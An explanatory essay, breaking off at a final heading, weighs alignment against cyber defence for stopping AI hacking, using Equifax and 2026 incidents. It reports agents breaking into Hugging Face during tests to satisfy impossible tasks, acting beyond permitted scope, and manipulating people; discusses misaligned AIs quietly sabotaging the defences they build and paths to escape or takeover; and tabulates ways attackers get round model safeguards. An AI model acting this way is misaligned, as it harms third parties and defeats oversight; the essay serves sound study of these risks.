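# Alignment or cyber defence: what could stop AI systems from hacking

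## How AI systems come to hack, and the two proposed protections

Hacking means gaining access to a computer system, or control over it, without the owner's permission. AI systems can now do this, largely as a by-product of being taught to program, since the code-reading skill that lets a model fix a flaw also lets it exploit one. A model that only answers questions can at most advise a human attacker, but an *agent*, meaning a model that takes many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, can carry out the attack. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, that nobody had reported an AI system conducting a real attack from start to finish. In July it emerged that OpenAI's agents, while being tested for hacking skill, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the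 world's AI software.

Researchers propose two protections. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, which includes not attacking others even when an attack would help with its task. *Cyber defence* is conventional security engineering, such as fixing flaws, limiting access, isolating systems from one another, detecting intruders and recovering from damage. Ivezic (2026) writes in *How a Misaligned AI Would Take Power* that alignment determines whether an AI system will try, and security determines whether it can. People in AI safety have long disagreed about which of the two to rely on, and the incidents of 2026 revived the disagreement, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Some writers hold that only alignment can stop a capable AI from hacking, while others hold that the world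 needs cyber defence however well alignment goes.

### How a break-in proceeds

The 2017 attack on Equifax, an American company that keeps consumer credit records, shows each stage of an ordinary break-in, though it did not involve AI.

The Equifax breach began with a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The flaw was in Apache Struts, a common toolkit for building websites, which Equifax used in the portal where consumers dispute their credit records. Dark Reading's *GAO Says Equifax Missed Flaws, Intrusion in Massive Breach* (2018) reports that attackers began scanning the company's systems within two days of the flaw's publication. Equifax learned of the flaw in March and told its system administrators to install the *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. But a patch protects only the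 machines it is installed on, and the notice never reached the person responsible for the portal. eSecurity Planet's *The IT Security Mistakes that Led to the Equifax Breach* counts this as one of many lapses. Had the flaw been a *zero-day*, one still unknown to the people who could fix it, Equifax would have had no patch to install.

To use a flaw, an attacker needs an *exploit*, a working method of taking advantage of it. The attackers had one on 13 May. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018), they planted "web shells", hidden programs that gave them remote control, and then found an unencrypted file of usernames and passwords. They used these to access 48 databases unrelated to the portal. They sent 9,000 queries and found unencrypted personal data 265 times. The device meant to inspect outgoing traffic had been idle for months because a security certificate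 had expired. Equifax noticed the intruders only when it renewed the certificate on 29 July, 76 days after the attack began. By then the attackers had accessed the records of at least 145.5 million people.

Equifax's own investigation, which GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) summarises for the US Congress, named four failures, each at a point where a defender could have intervened. The company did not identify the unpatched server, separate the portal from the other databases, handle stored data carefully, or detect the theft while it was happening. Security engineers call the general remedy *defence in depth*, which means using several layers of protection so that the others still work if one fails. If four independent layers each stop half of all attackers, only one attacker in sixteen gets through. This calculation overstates the protection when the layers share a weakness, as they did at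 Equifax, where the same neglect affected all of them.

An AI attacker goes through the same stages with much less human labour. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes the Hugging Face case, in which a malicious dataset ran code on a server and the intruder then captured internal credentials and moved through the company's systems over a weekend, taking thousands of actions. At the credentials stage, agents are very good at finding logins that people have left exposed on the internet, according to Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots*. For the first stage, Bengio and colleagues cite a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system working alone found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software.

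### Three sources of attack

An AI-enabled attack can start with the model, with the person using it, or with someone who has taken the model out of its maker's control. Alignment and cyber defence affect these cases differently.

*Rogue AI* is an AI system acting against the intent of the people who built and run it, whatever the cause. This can happen without malice: when the intended way to complete a task and earn a score is slow or closed, an agent may find that breaking into a system is a shorter route. Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. The Indian Express reports that some of the tasks OpenAI had set before the attack were effectively impossible to complete as intended, and that the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test. The expert in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* rejects the word "rogue" for this, arguing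 that capability is not intent and blaming careless engineers and a system that did exactly what it was told. The distinction matters less to Hugging Face as the victim than to the choice of remedy, since carelessness calls for better containment and a disposition to cheat calls for better training.

In misuse, the model obeys a user who wants to break into a system. Bengio and colleagues mention a November 2025 report by an AI developer about an attacker who used the company's models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion and stepped in only for critical decisions. Developers try to prevent misuse with *refusal safeguards*, meaning training and filters that make a model decline dangerous requests. These safeguards are narrower than alignment, and strict filters also hamper defenders, because a request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same from an attacker as from the program's owner.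 Prompt injection is a mixed case in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or database and the agent that reads them follows them. The agent counts as rogue because it is acting against its own user, even though a human attacker is behind it.

In the remaining case, the maker no longer controls the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the files of an *open-weight model*, so its maker cannot enforce safeguards, and users can remove those it shipped with. A thief who copies a company's private model can do the same. In *Rogue AI*, Furze mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. Even if a laboratory aligns its own model well, an attacker can run a different one. Preventing the theft of private models also depends on cyber defence.

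The victim's defences work against confused agents, criminals and stolen models. A patched server, for example, resists an exploit no matter which of them sends it.

### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

Reports of "rogue AI" also group together events that differ considerably in seriousness. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four types. Breaking *in* is gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, as happened to Equifax. Breaking *out* is leaving the enclosure where the operators meant to keep the AI system, usually a *sandbox* (a computing environment with restricted access to everything outside it). Both have happened. Sourbut regards the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, as hypothetical but perhaps near.

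An AI agent can break into outside systems without first escaping its sandbox. Scientific American reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 test runs, some of them aimed at real people. The agents could do this without leaving their sandboxes because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. The Hugging Face incident involved both an escape and a break-in, in that order.

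Lasting escape would take much more than either. An AI system would have to keep running where its operators could neither reach it nor shut it down. It would need to get the model's files copied, find machines to run them on, and stay hidden or hard to dislodge for as long as people were looking. An insider, by contrast, needs no exploit, because the organisation has already given the insider access.

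The distinctions also show whose defences matter in each case. The target has to prevent a break-in, while the developer has to prevent a break-out. Developers' sandboxes have had less attention than one might expect. The Harvard security researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) published work in 2025 on software and hardware that would make sandboxes harder to escape, when some people still dismissed the danger as science fiction. The defenders against a lasting escape would include everyone who rents out or owns many computers.

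### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Only alignment can stop AI hacking" and "we need cyber defence however well alignment goes" sound like opposites. Taken literally they are both claims about what is necessary, and both can be true. Much of the quarrel comes from hearing a claim of necessity as one of sufficiency. There are four claims to keep apart:

- Alignment is necessary: without it, no defence keeps the harm tolerable.
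- Alignment is sufficient: with it, the harm is tolerable whatever the state of the defences.
- Defence is necessary: without it, no degree of alignment keeps the harm tolerable.
- Defence is sufficient: with it, the harm is tolerable however badly alignment goes.

Whether a protection is sufficient depends on how much hacking counts as tolerable. No measure eliminates hacking, and societies already live with a great deal of it. Sourbut puts the global damage from ordinary cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year and still calls it largely manageable. Someone thinking about an AI takeover will set a different threshold, and may disagree with a bank's security chief about what is sufficient even if they agree on every fact.

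Four of the six possible pairs are compatible without further assumptions. The other two are compatible only if alignment and defence depend on each other in a particular way.

| Claims held together | Compatible? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment necessary, alignment sufficient | Yes | Everything turns on alignment |
| Defence necessary, defence sufficient | Yes | Everything turns on defence |
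| Alignment necessary, defence necessary | Yes | Neither is enough alone |
| Alignment sufficient, defence sufficient | Yes | Either one would do |
| Alignment sufficient, defence necessary | Only if alignment always brings good defence with it | Aligned AI secures the world's software |
| Defence sufficient, alignment necessary | Only if good defence is out of reach without alignment | Misaligned AI cannot be trusted to build the defences |

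Real people hold several of these positions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, is close to holding that both protections are necessary. In lectures published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes for models that cheat, and that developers should probably slow down until security and governance are good enough. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi (2026) summarises the advice as a pause until both security and alignment are ready. Christiano is discussing the risk of AI overthrowing governments, so his standard for "tolerable" is specific to that threat.

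Fewer people argue that defence alone would be enough. One who does, an anonymous reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, reasons that every program starts with no code and therefore no vulnerabilities, and that every purely software hack has exploited a missing security check, so programmers with enough resources could close every unwanted path. The reader grants that this is extremely hard and makes an exception for stolen or guessed credentials. That exception is large, as the Equifax breach shows. The attackers needed a missing check to get into the portal, but they reached the 48 other databases with passwords they had found in a file.

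### Attempts and successes

Risk analysts have a simple way of putting the two protections on one scale. The NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards agency, treats the likelihood that someone initiates an attack separately from the likelihood that the attack then does harm. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* illustrates the split with a website under threat of deliberate overload: the analyst estimates how likely attacks are, then how probable it is that an attack takes the site down, and combines the two. In symbols,

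P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt),

and multiplying by the damage that a success would do gives the expected harm. Alignment acts on the first factor and cyber defence on the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies run agents on a million tasks, that an agent attempts a break-in on one task in 10,000, and that one attempt in 100 succeeds. That makes 100 attempts and, on average, one successful break-in. Making attempts ten times rarer lowers the average to 0.1, and so does making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed. If either rate were zero, the other would not matter, and people who call one protection sufficient have this case in mind. If neither is zero, growth in the number of tasks offsets the gain. After either tenfold improvement, running ten million tasks brings the average back to one.

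The total number of attempted attacks is the sum of those by rogue agents, by people misusing models and by people running stripped-down models. A company that aligns its own model perfectly removes only its own rogue agents' attempts from this total. Better defence lowers the success rate of every attacker, including humans, but only at the targets that adopt it.

The two factors in the formula are not independent, so it would be a mistake to estimate them separately and multiply. AI increasingly builds the defences. Bengio and colleagues describe security agents that find and fix flaws, and proposals to have AI rewrite large bodies of code to make them safer. If those systems are misaligned, both factors get worse. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* points out that more capable models are better able to sabotage computer security slowly while deployed just as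 their developers intended. Weak security can also increase attempts. At a laboratory, it lets thieves take a model and remove its safeguards, or lets an intruder tamper with its training. At a target, it can attract attackers, who scan the internet for machines that run vulnerable software.

Multiplying the average attempt rate by the average success rate can understate the risk of a successful attack. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the good one, an agent attempts an attack on 1% of some set of risky tasks, and 10% of attempts succeed. In the bad one, misaligned systems attempt attacks on 19% of the tasks and have also weakened the defences, so 50% of attempts succeed. The average attempt rate is 10% and the average success rate is 30%, which multiply to 3%. But the true average is the mean of 0.1% and 9.5%, or 4.8%, which is more than 50% higher. Nearly all of that risk comes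 from the future in which both protections fail together.

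## The case that only alignment can stop a capable AI from hacking

The writers who defend this view mostly have in mind an AI system that can out-hack any human, and they want to prevent a takeover rather than ordinary theft. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) writes that it may be tolerable for weaker AIs to be misaligned, but the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned. Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds misaligned AI that takes over the world. If he is right, alignment is necessary, but cyber defence can still be useful.

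Five arguments support the claim that only alignment can stop a capable AI from hacking. Some already hold for the agents of 2026, while others assume an AI far beyond human skill. All five reflect pessimism about outwitting a smarter opponent.

### Security against a smarter opponent

*AI safety mindset*, a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains the source of this pessimism. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. He extends a joke by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier to describe three grades of security: one that keeps your little brother out of your files, one that keeps out major governments, and one that prevents a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at everything) from getting what it wants. He considers the third unobtainable, and adds that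 people who had it would find it very hard to know that they did.

He illustrates this with a story about a password. A builder writes a program that performs a dangerous action only when it receives the right password. The builder proves mathematically that the program can reply only "Yep" or "Nope", inspects the chip under a microscope and locks the machine in a fortress. A cryptographer can still extract the password by timing the replies. The program compares a guess with the stored password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail. The cryptographer finds the first character this way, then the second, and so on. If the password has 20 characters drawn from an alphabet of 64, there are about 10^36 possibilities, far too many to try. The timing method needs at most 64 × 20 = 1,280 different guesses,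 each repeated often enough to average out the noise.

The builder's proof was correct, but it did not cover time. Yudkowsky compares this with bridge-building, where an engineer needs to find one design that stands up. A security engineer needs a design that withstands every attack, or at least every attack the opponent can think of, and a cleverer opponent can think of more.

Yudkowsky grants that defenders can reach the second grade. With tremendous effort, they can make it so expensive to read someone's files over the internet that a government has to send a burglar instead. But he doubts that any such effort would be enough when the gap in ability is more like that between a mouse and a human. He advises avoiding such an opponent altogether, so the first line of defence should be an AI that does not want to hurt you. He allows that a concrete bunker lined with explosives may be a sensible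 precaution in case that fails.

The story shows that a defender can be certain and still be wrong, which is a weaker claim than "unobtainable". Human researchers discovered timing attacks, and human engineers know how to prevent them by making every reply take the same time. Whether human defenders could ever eliminate all such oversights is a matter of judgement, and Yudkowsky thinks they will not.

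### The attacker picks the target

The builder's machine was at least a well-guarded one. Most machines are not, and an attacker can choose among them.

In *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a researcher in programming tools asked how much the risk from AI would fall if engineers had removed nearly all vulnerabilities from important software and replaced most old systems. The longest answer came from a practitioner who had worked full-time in security for about 25 years. They thought these changes would help, but not much unless defenders came very close to perfection. An attacker goes for the weakest target that serves its purpose, so people would have to harden everything before the attacker appeared.

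A little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. If N machines would serve the attacker equally well, and each independently has a probability q of containing an opening that the attacker can use, then

P(at least one opening) = 1 − (1 − q)^N.

If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting into each of 1,000 machines, its chance of getting into at least one is more than 99.99%. To bring that overall chance below 10%, defenders would have to reduce the chance for each machine to about one in 9,500.

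Actual defences fall far short of this. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites a 2024 survey of industrial operators in which only 15% of organisations installed patches monthly or more often, and nearly half worried about having to stop their equipment. *Cybersecurity and AI* reports that CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, often needs a subpoena to learn who owns a vulnerable system, and that most of the problems it detects go unfixed for the rest of the year. According to Schneier on Security (2026), patches must now be installed "immediately", because AI can work out from a published patch how to attack machines that do not yet have it.

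For a long time, poorly defended organisations had some protection because attacking them was not worth an expert's time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents remove this protection. An agent can tailor attacks to thousands of targets and make a profit even if only a small fraction of the attacks succeed. This argument does not depend on agents being more skilled than human experts.

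How well the formula applies depends on what the attacker wants. A rogue AI looking for computing power can use almost any server, so the formula applies with a very large N. An attacker after one particular database cannot switch to an easier target, although it can still choose the weakest way into the organisation that holds the database. Hardening a few critical systems therefore helps more than the formula suggests if the harm that matters can only come through those systems.

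People who argue that every target must be defended, because attackers can choose which to attack, also seem committed to saying that every model must be aligned, because attackers can choose which to use. Kokotajlo's rule avoids this problem by requiring only the strongest systems to be aligned, presumably because they could keep the weaker ones in check. But keeping them in check would itself require some defence.

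Kokotajlo accepts that protecting potential victims is better than hunting down attackers when both are possible, but he says protection is not always feasible. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers because nobody has found a practical way to make everyone impossible to kill. He thinks superintelligence is a similar case.

### Layers that buy time

The researcher who opened the LessWrong discussion objected that the practitioner had left out defence in depth. Breaking into one application no longer gives an intruder control of the whole machine if, for instance, administrators use SELinux, a part of Linux that restricts what each program may do.

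In reply, the practitioner distinguished two meanings of "defence in depth". In an IT department, it usually means barriers that slow an intruder down. After each one, the intruder has to look around and plan again, which gives staff time to notice. Among software developers, it can also mean several mechanisms, each meant to stop the intruder completely, in the hope that at least one has no usable flaw.

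A barrier that delays attackers works if breaking it takes longer than detecting and expelling them. Suppose a human attacker needs five days to break through and the defenders need two days to respond. An attacker working a hundred times faster would break through in 72 minutes, well before the defenders had finished. The practitioner, who said explicitly that they were not treating the AI as magic, thought this speed alone would probably be enough to defeat such a barrier, even if the AI were no better than people at finding flaws.

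Mechanisms that should stop the intruder outright often share a weakness, as Equifax's layers did. The controls inside a machine generally depend on its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can defeat all of them at once. Administrators also make mistakes, or switch SELinux off because it is inconvenient. The practitioner expected that, given a foothold on almost any working machine and a few weeks or months, they could gain total control of it, though they did not consider themselves an up-to-date professional. In their experience, when organisations hire skilled people to test their defences and do not restrict them, the testers nearly always break in. Two decades of improvements had made break-ins harder, but mostly just enough that attackers would choose another victim.

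The practitioner was sceptical that defenders could keep up by automating their response. Vendors had long promised this without making it work, and attackers could often use automatic responses for their own ends. If an attacker were as clever as a person but faster, the automatic defender would have to be just as clever and fast, and nobody would have one until after they needed it.

The Hugging Face break-in supports the worry about speed but contradicts some of the rest of the case. SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed* reports that OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions, most of which led nowhere, at a volume no human attacker could sustain. A capable human could have found the same flaws, so here too an attacker did not need superhuman skill. The agents' advantage was persistence. But Hugging Face's own AI-assisted detection gave the first warning, and analysis agents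 then reconstructed the attack within hours. Automated defence was therefore useful, though it came too late to keep the intruders out. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta, goes further in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, arguing that AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because it is good at monitoring networks.

I would put the practitioner's conclusion more narrowly, then: delay is worth little to a defender who is much slower than the attacker.

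 A defender with equally fast AI is in a much better position, provided that the AI is on the defender's side.

### Who writes the defences

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay arguing that defensive technology could frustrate the takeover in *AI 2027*. When Kokotajlo reposted it for discussion, Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected that the best AIs in the scenario all belong to one coalition, which would have to produce the defensive technology. If a defence would block their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. He doubted that more competition would solve this, because even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

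Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeover, wondered whether the AIs could do this without giving themselves away. If OpenBrain's employees wanted good defences because they did not want to die, they could ask their AI for the 50 most promising projects and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson admitted that OpenBrain would probably not go to so much trouble, and that it was unclear how much doing so would help.

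Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. Many people would like to stop AI companies from amassing unaccountable power, and outside experts could easily list the ten best reforms. He thought it quite plausible that OpenAI was carrying out none of them, yet there was no public agreement that this was sinister. In the same way, OpenBrain's AIs could make a show of working on all sorts of defences except the ones that would stop them. Some employees would conclude that the AIs were evil, but they would not be able to convince enough of the others.

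Lukas Finnveden, another participant, pointed out that the analogy depends on who is complaining. A few non-profits would have little effect on OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together would have a substantial one, and a company's power over its own AI looks more like the latter. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all want the defences and distrust the AI, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trust it. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people already suspect the AI when they ask it to build their defences.

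Davidson's test is also limited because it can reveal a project missing from the AI's list, but not the poor versions of projects that Demski also mentioned. A security program with one deliberate flaw would look fine on the list, so someone would have to find the flaw. That is possible while human experts can still follow the work, but it gets harder as the AI surpasses them.

Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular plan of attack by a misaligned AI. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then, and fears that a defender six months behind would lose. Davidson thinks a six-month lag would be fine, because an AI takeover would also have to wait years for physical infrastructure. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several US companies were within three months of the frontier, but at least one would need to have aligned its AI,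 and he expects that work to set a company back by more than three months. Finnveden adds that if all the leading AIs are misaligned, they may cooperate against humanity. Davidson replies that people could offer the AIs deals too, and that a single informer among them could expose the rest.

Steve Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects even good AIs to lose to out-of-control ones in many scenarios, partly because attack can be easier than defence and partly because people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act. He thinks better cybersecurity is unlikely to solve this.

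Of the five arguments, this one depends most on future systems. It requires AIs that are misaligned, hide their misalignment, and do work that nobody else can check. The premise that AIs will do the work is already coming true, though, since developers increasingly rely on AI to find and fix flaws.

### Closing one route of several

Even if defenders made the world's computers impenetrable, AIs might still be able to take over by other means. Christiano and Wiblin list hacking as only one of the advantages AIs might have over humanity, alongside politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky sketches a takeover without any hacking, in which the AI uses ordinary internet access to place orders with legitimate companies and persuades or bribes someone who doesn't know they are working for an AI.

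Kokotajlo similarly argues that securing the French power grid against superintelligent hacking would not be enough, because France would still face an army of robots built by the world's largest economies.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are four independent routes to a takeover, one of which is hacking, and that defenders have an 80% chance of blocking each. The chance that they block all four is 0.8^4, or 41%. Perfect cyber defence would raise this only to 0.8^3, or 51%, because the other three routes would remain. Much of alignment's appeal is that, if it worked, it would deal with all the routes at once.

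But the routes are probably not independent. An AI that cannot hack will find it harder to steal money, seize other people's robots or copy itself onto machines nobody is watching. The gain from closing the hacking route could therefore be larger than ten percentage points.

The argument is also only partly about hacking. It shows that cyber defence cannot prevent every kind of takeover, but not that it cannot prevent hacking, so a hospital that wants to keep intruders out of its records has no reason to be discouraged by it. Persuasion does bear on hacking, because an attacker can get in by manipulating someone who has a password. Yudkowsky describes human brains as complicated, poorly understood systems with no security guarantees, and thinks it extremely likely that a superhuman AI able to show people information could manipulate them.

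An AI no longer has to be superhuman to do milder versions of this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an essay marking a year since the book of the same name, mentions an incident in July in which Anthropic's agents manipulated people, whereas OpenAI's had attacked computers.

### Defences that come after the disaster

Building defences early might reduce these problems, but Yudkowsky doubts that people will do it. In the July 2025 discussion, he responded to those who hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI as long as AI improves gradually. By then, people had reportedly developed delusions in long conversations with chatbots. He asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even a disaster does not reliably produce a response, since after Covid-19 governments did not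 shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

Less than a year later Anthropic provided something of a counterexample. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the company decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to release publicly. Instead it gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, under the name Project Glasswing. Zvi writes in *Claude Mythos #2* that the aim was to patch as much of the most important software as possible before the world entered "a very different era". Yudkowsky and his co-authors themselves describe Glasswing as an attempt to forestall a crisis.

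So people do sometimes start early. But Yudkowsky said only that this is unusual, and one exception does not refute him. Fifty organisations are also very few compared with the millions of people who look after computers. Three months after Glasswing began, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face through the kinds of weakness that SC Media would expect in any such platform.

The security engineer Zack Korman is much less worried about defences coming late. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, hosted by Liron Shapira, he argues that bad things can happen without causing extinction, and that people will then have a chance to stop them. He expects people to learn plenty from security failures. Shapira thinks nobody at the AI companies has a button that would stop everything.

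Neither of them can settle this by pointing to past failures, because it depends on how large the first really serious one will be. If it is like the Hugging Face break-in, learning from it is a reasonable plan. Yudkowsky's argument fully applies only if people cannot recover from that failure, which requires a far more capable attacker than any so far.

### How capable the attacker has to be

One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that better security would make little difference at any level of AI ability. They argued that a godlike superintelligence would win regardless, and that no realistic standard of security would hold against an AI as good at breaking into systems as the rest of humanity put together. They thought a weaker AI was probably not lethal without human help.

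Another participant said security would matter a great deal against an AI that is better than people at language and code but worse at anything physical, much as today's systems are. Hacking would be its best weapon, and impenetrable computers would take that away. It might acquire physical skills later, but this would require real-world experiments, which take time. A third participant agreed that security can provide time, for example by preventing thieves from launching an unfinished AI that its developer had paused to work on alignment. But this participant thought the time is valuable only if someone uses it to solve the underlying problem.

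Much then depends on how long AI stays weak enough for defences to contain it. In *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect this period to be short. They note that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. However, an attacker on the internet does not have the fixed rules and perfect simulator that AI had in Go.

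Some people who hold this view think the danger begins before superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they coordinated, by outnumbering people and controlling more resources. In hacking, at least, AI has already reached that level. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, says in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that Mythos is better than some of the best human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, or close to the very best.

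*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) rejects the conclusion that only alignment can stop a capable AI, arguing that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. Kokotajlo does not go that far, but he agrees with Buterin that if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive, there is more room to develop and deploy defences. Zvi reports that Christiano sees a reasonable chance that AI much better than humans at almost everything will exist within a year. Most industrial operators in the IAPS survey would install patches only a few times in that period.

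## The case that cyber defence is needed however well alignment goes

Even if alignment succeeds, and every agent that the leading AI companies release would fail a task rather than break into somebody else's system, criminals and spies would still want to break in, and some of them would have capable AI. People who argue for cyber defence start from this threat, so most of their arguments hold whether alignment is hard or easy. A few of them would replace controls on AI models with cyber defence, but most want both.

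### Other people's models

In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, written soon after the Hugging Face break-in, Bruce Schneier argues that many models could have done what OpenAI's did. An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the surrounding program that decides what the model sees, which tools it can use and what happens to its output. A small, cheap model in a good harness can match a stronger model in a crude one. Schneier's example is the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller model to reproduce Mythos's results in finding vulnerabilities. He also ranks Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with its American competitors, and puts any American lead at a few months. So even if OpenAI and Anthropic aligned their models perfectly, someone who wanted to attack a hospital would use another one.

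Zhuo and colleagues had made the same argument in more detail in February. They consider an attacker who wants money, has good technical skills and access to the best agents, and lacks only labour. They describe five ways developers try to stop a model from helping such a person, and a way round each.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes malware, exploits and leaked passwords from the training text | Relies on the model's general skill at reasoning about code, or lets it look things up while it works |
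| Safety training | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests | Disguises the goal, or retrains the model cheaply |
| Editing the model's internal representations | Weakens patterns inside the network that accompany harmful behaviour | Changes the context slightly, or sets a long task over which the edit loses its effect |
| Output filters | Screens requests and replies | Spreads the attack over many harmless-looking steps, or runs a copy without filters |
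| Access controls | Lets only approved users reach the model | Uses an open-weight model, a leaked copy or an imitation |

Better training might help a model recognise a disguised request, but it cannot stop an attacker from retraining a copy of the model. Because the case for cyber defence depends on the risk of retraining, it would still hold after any advance in alignment short of a model that nobody can retrain.

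Zhuo and colleagues also consider the objection that criminals will be slow to adopt agents, because an intrusion takes stealth and discipline and agents are erratic. They answer that the first phishing kits (ready-made packages for tricking people into giving up their passwords) were unreliable too but still made money. Attackers can also limit automation to the laborious parts of an intrusion.

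In a hypothetical example, a company faces 100 attempted break-ins, of which 10 come from rogue agents, 20 from criminals using the leading companies' models, 30 from criminals using open-weight models and 40 from criminals without AI. Perfect alignment would remove the 10 from rogue agents. Perfect refusal safeguards would also remove the 20 from criminals using the leading companies' models if those criminals gave up, but many would switch to open-weight models. At least 70 attempts would remain. A defence that stopped half of all 100 attempts would do more good than removing those 30.

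This count treats all attempts alike. Kokotajlo would object to that, because he worries mainly about the most powerful AIs. A lead of a few months also helps if defenders use the newer model to fix flaws before attackers catch up, as Anthropic tried to arrange with Mythos. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences within a few months if it can. The lead would give a business that followed this advice time to do so before attackers caught up.

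Cyber defence also has a coverage problem. An aligned model leaves every target alone, including a clinic with no IT staff, whereas a patch helps only where somebody installs it. If a criminal uses an open-weight model to attack an unpatched clinic, neither alignment nor the patch protects it.

### What a model cannot know

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see a more basic problem than open weights. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks.

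Their example is a phishing attack on an employee of a large company. The attacker's program has a model scan social media profiles, pick out people who have posted personal details, and write each of them a persuasive message. Later steps use the passwords the victims give away. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and only the attacker's program contains the plan that connects them. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or theft.

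Developers could supply more context, for instance by giving the model access to the user's personal information so it could judge the user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make things worse, because it would violate *least privilege*, the rule that each program should have only the access its job requires, and give attackers a new way to steal the personal data. They conclude that safeguards inside a model will either block legitimate work or fail against people who misuse abilities that look harmless.

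They would therefore place the main protection "downstream", where the attack arrives. Defences against phishing include filters that scan incoming mail, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff who know what to look for. All of these were developed against human attackers, and none depends on knowing who or what wrote the email. AI can also strengthen defences. Google has added language models to its *fuzzing* tools, which feed a program many odd inputs to find those that make it malfunction. When Mythos found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, Kapoor told the podcast AI Summer that this fitted a familiar pattern, citing fuzzing as the precedent.

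The argument about missing context is convincing for a single email, but much less so for an agent that carries out a whole intrusion, because that agent has the context. OpenAI's agents, for example, were inside another company's servers, using that company's credentials. An attacker can hide the plan by handing out the steps separately, but must then build the program that joins them, which takes some of the labour that agents were supposed to save. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also look at all of a customer's requests together. The missing context is therefore a good reason to doubt refusal safeguards, but a weaker reason to doubt that developers can train agents not to break into systems on their own initiative.

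Narayanan and Kapoor would use the same downstream defences against misaligned AI. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help find out. One of their reasons is that organisations try new systems on minor tasks first. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions.

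The Hugging Face break-in fits this account only partly. OpenAI's agents pursued their goal too literally, and they did so during a test, but the test harmed a company that had no part in it. Testing a system early is a safeguard only if the developer can contain the test, which is a job for security engineers.

### When only one side improves

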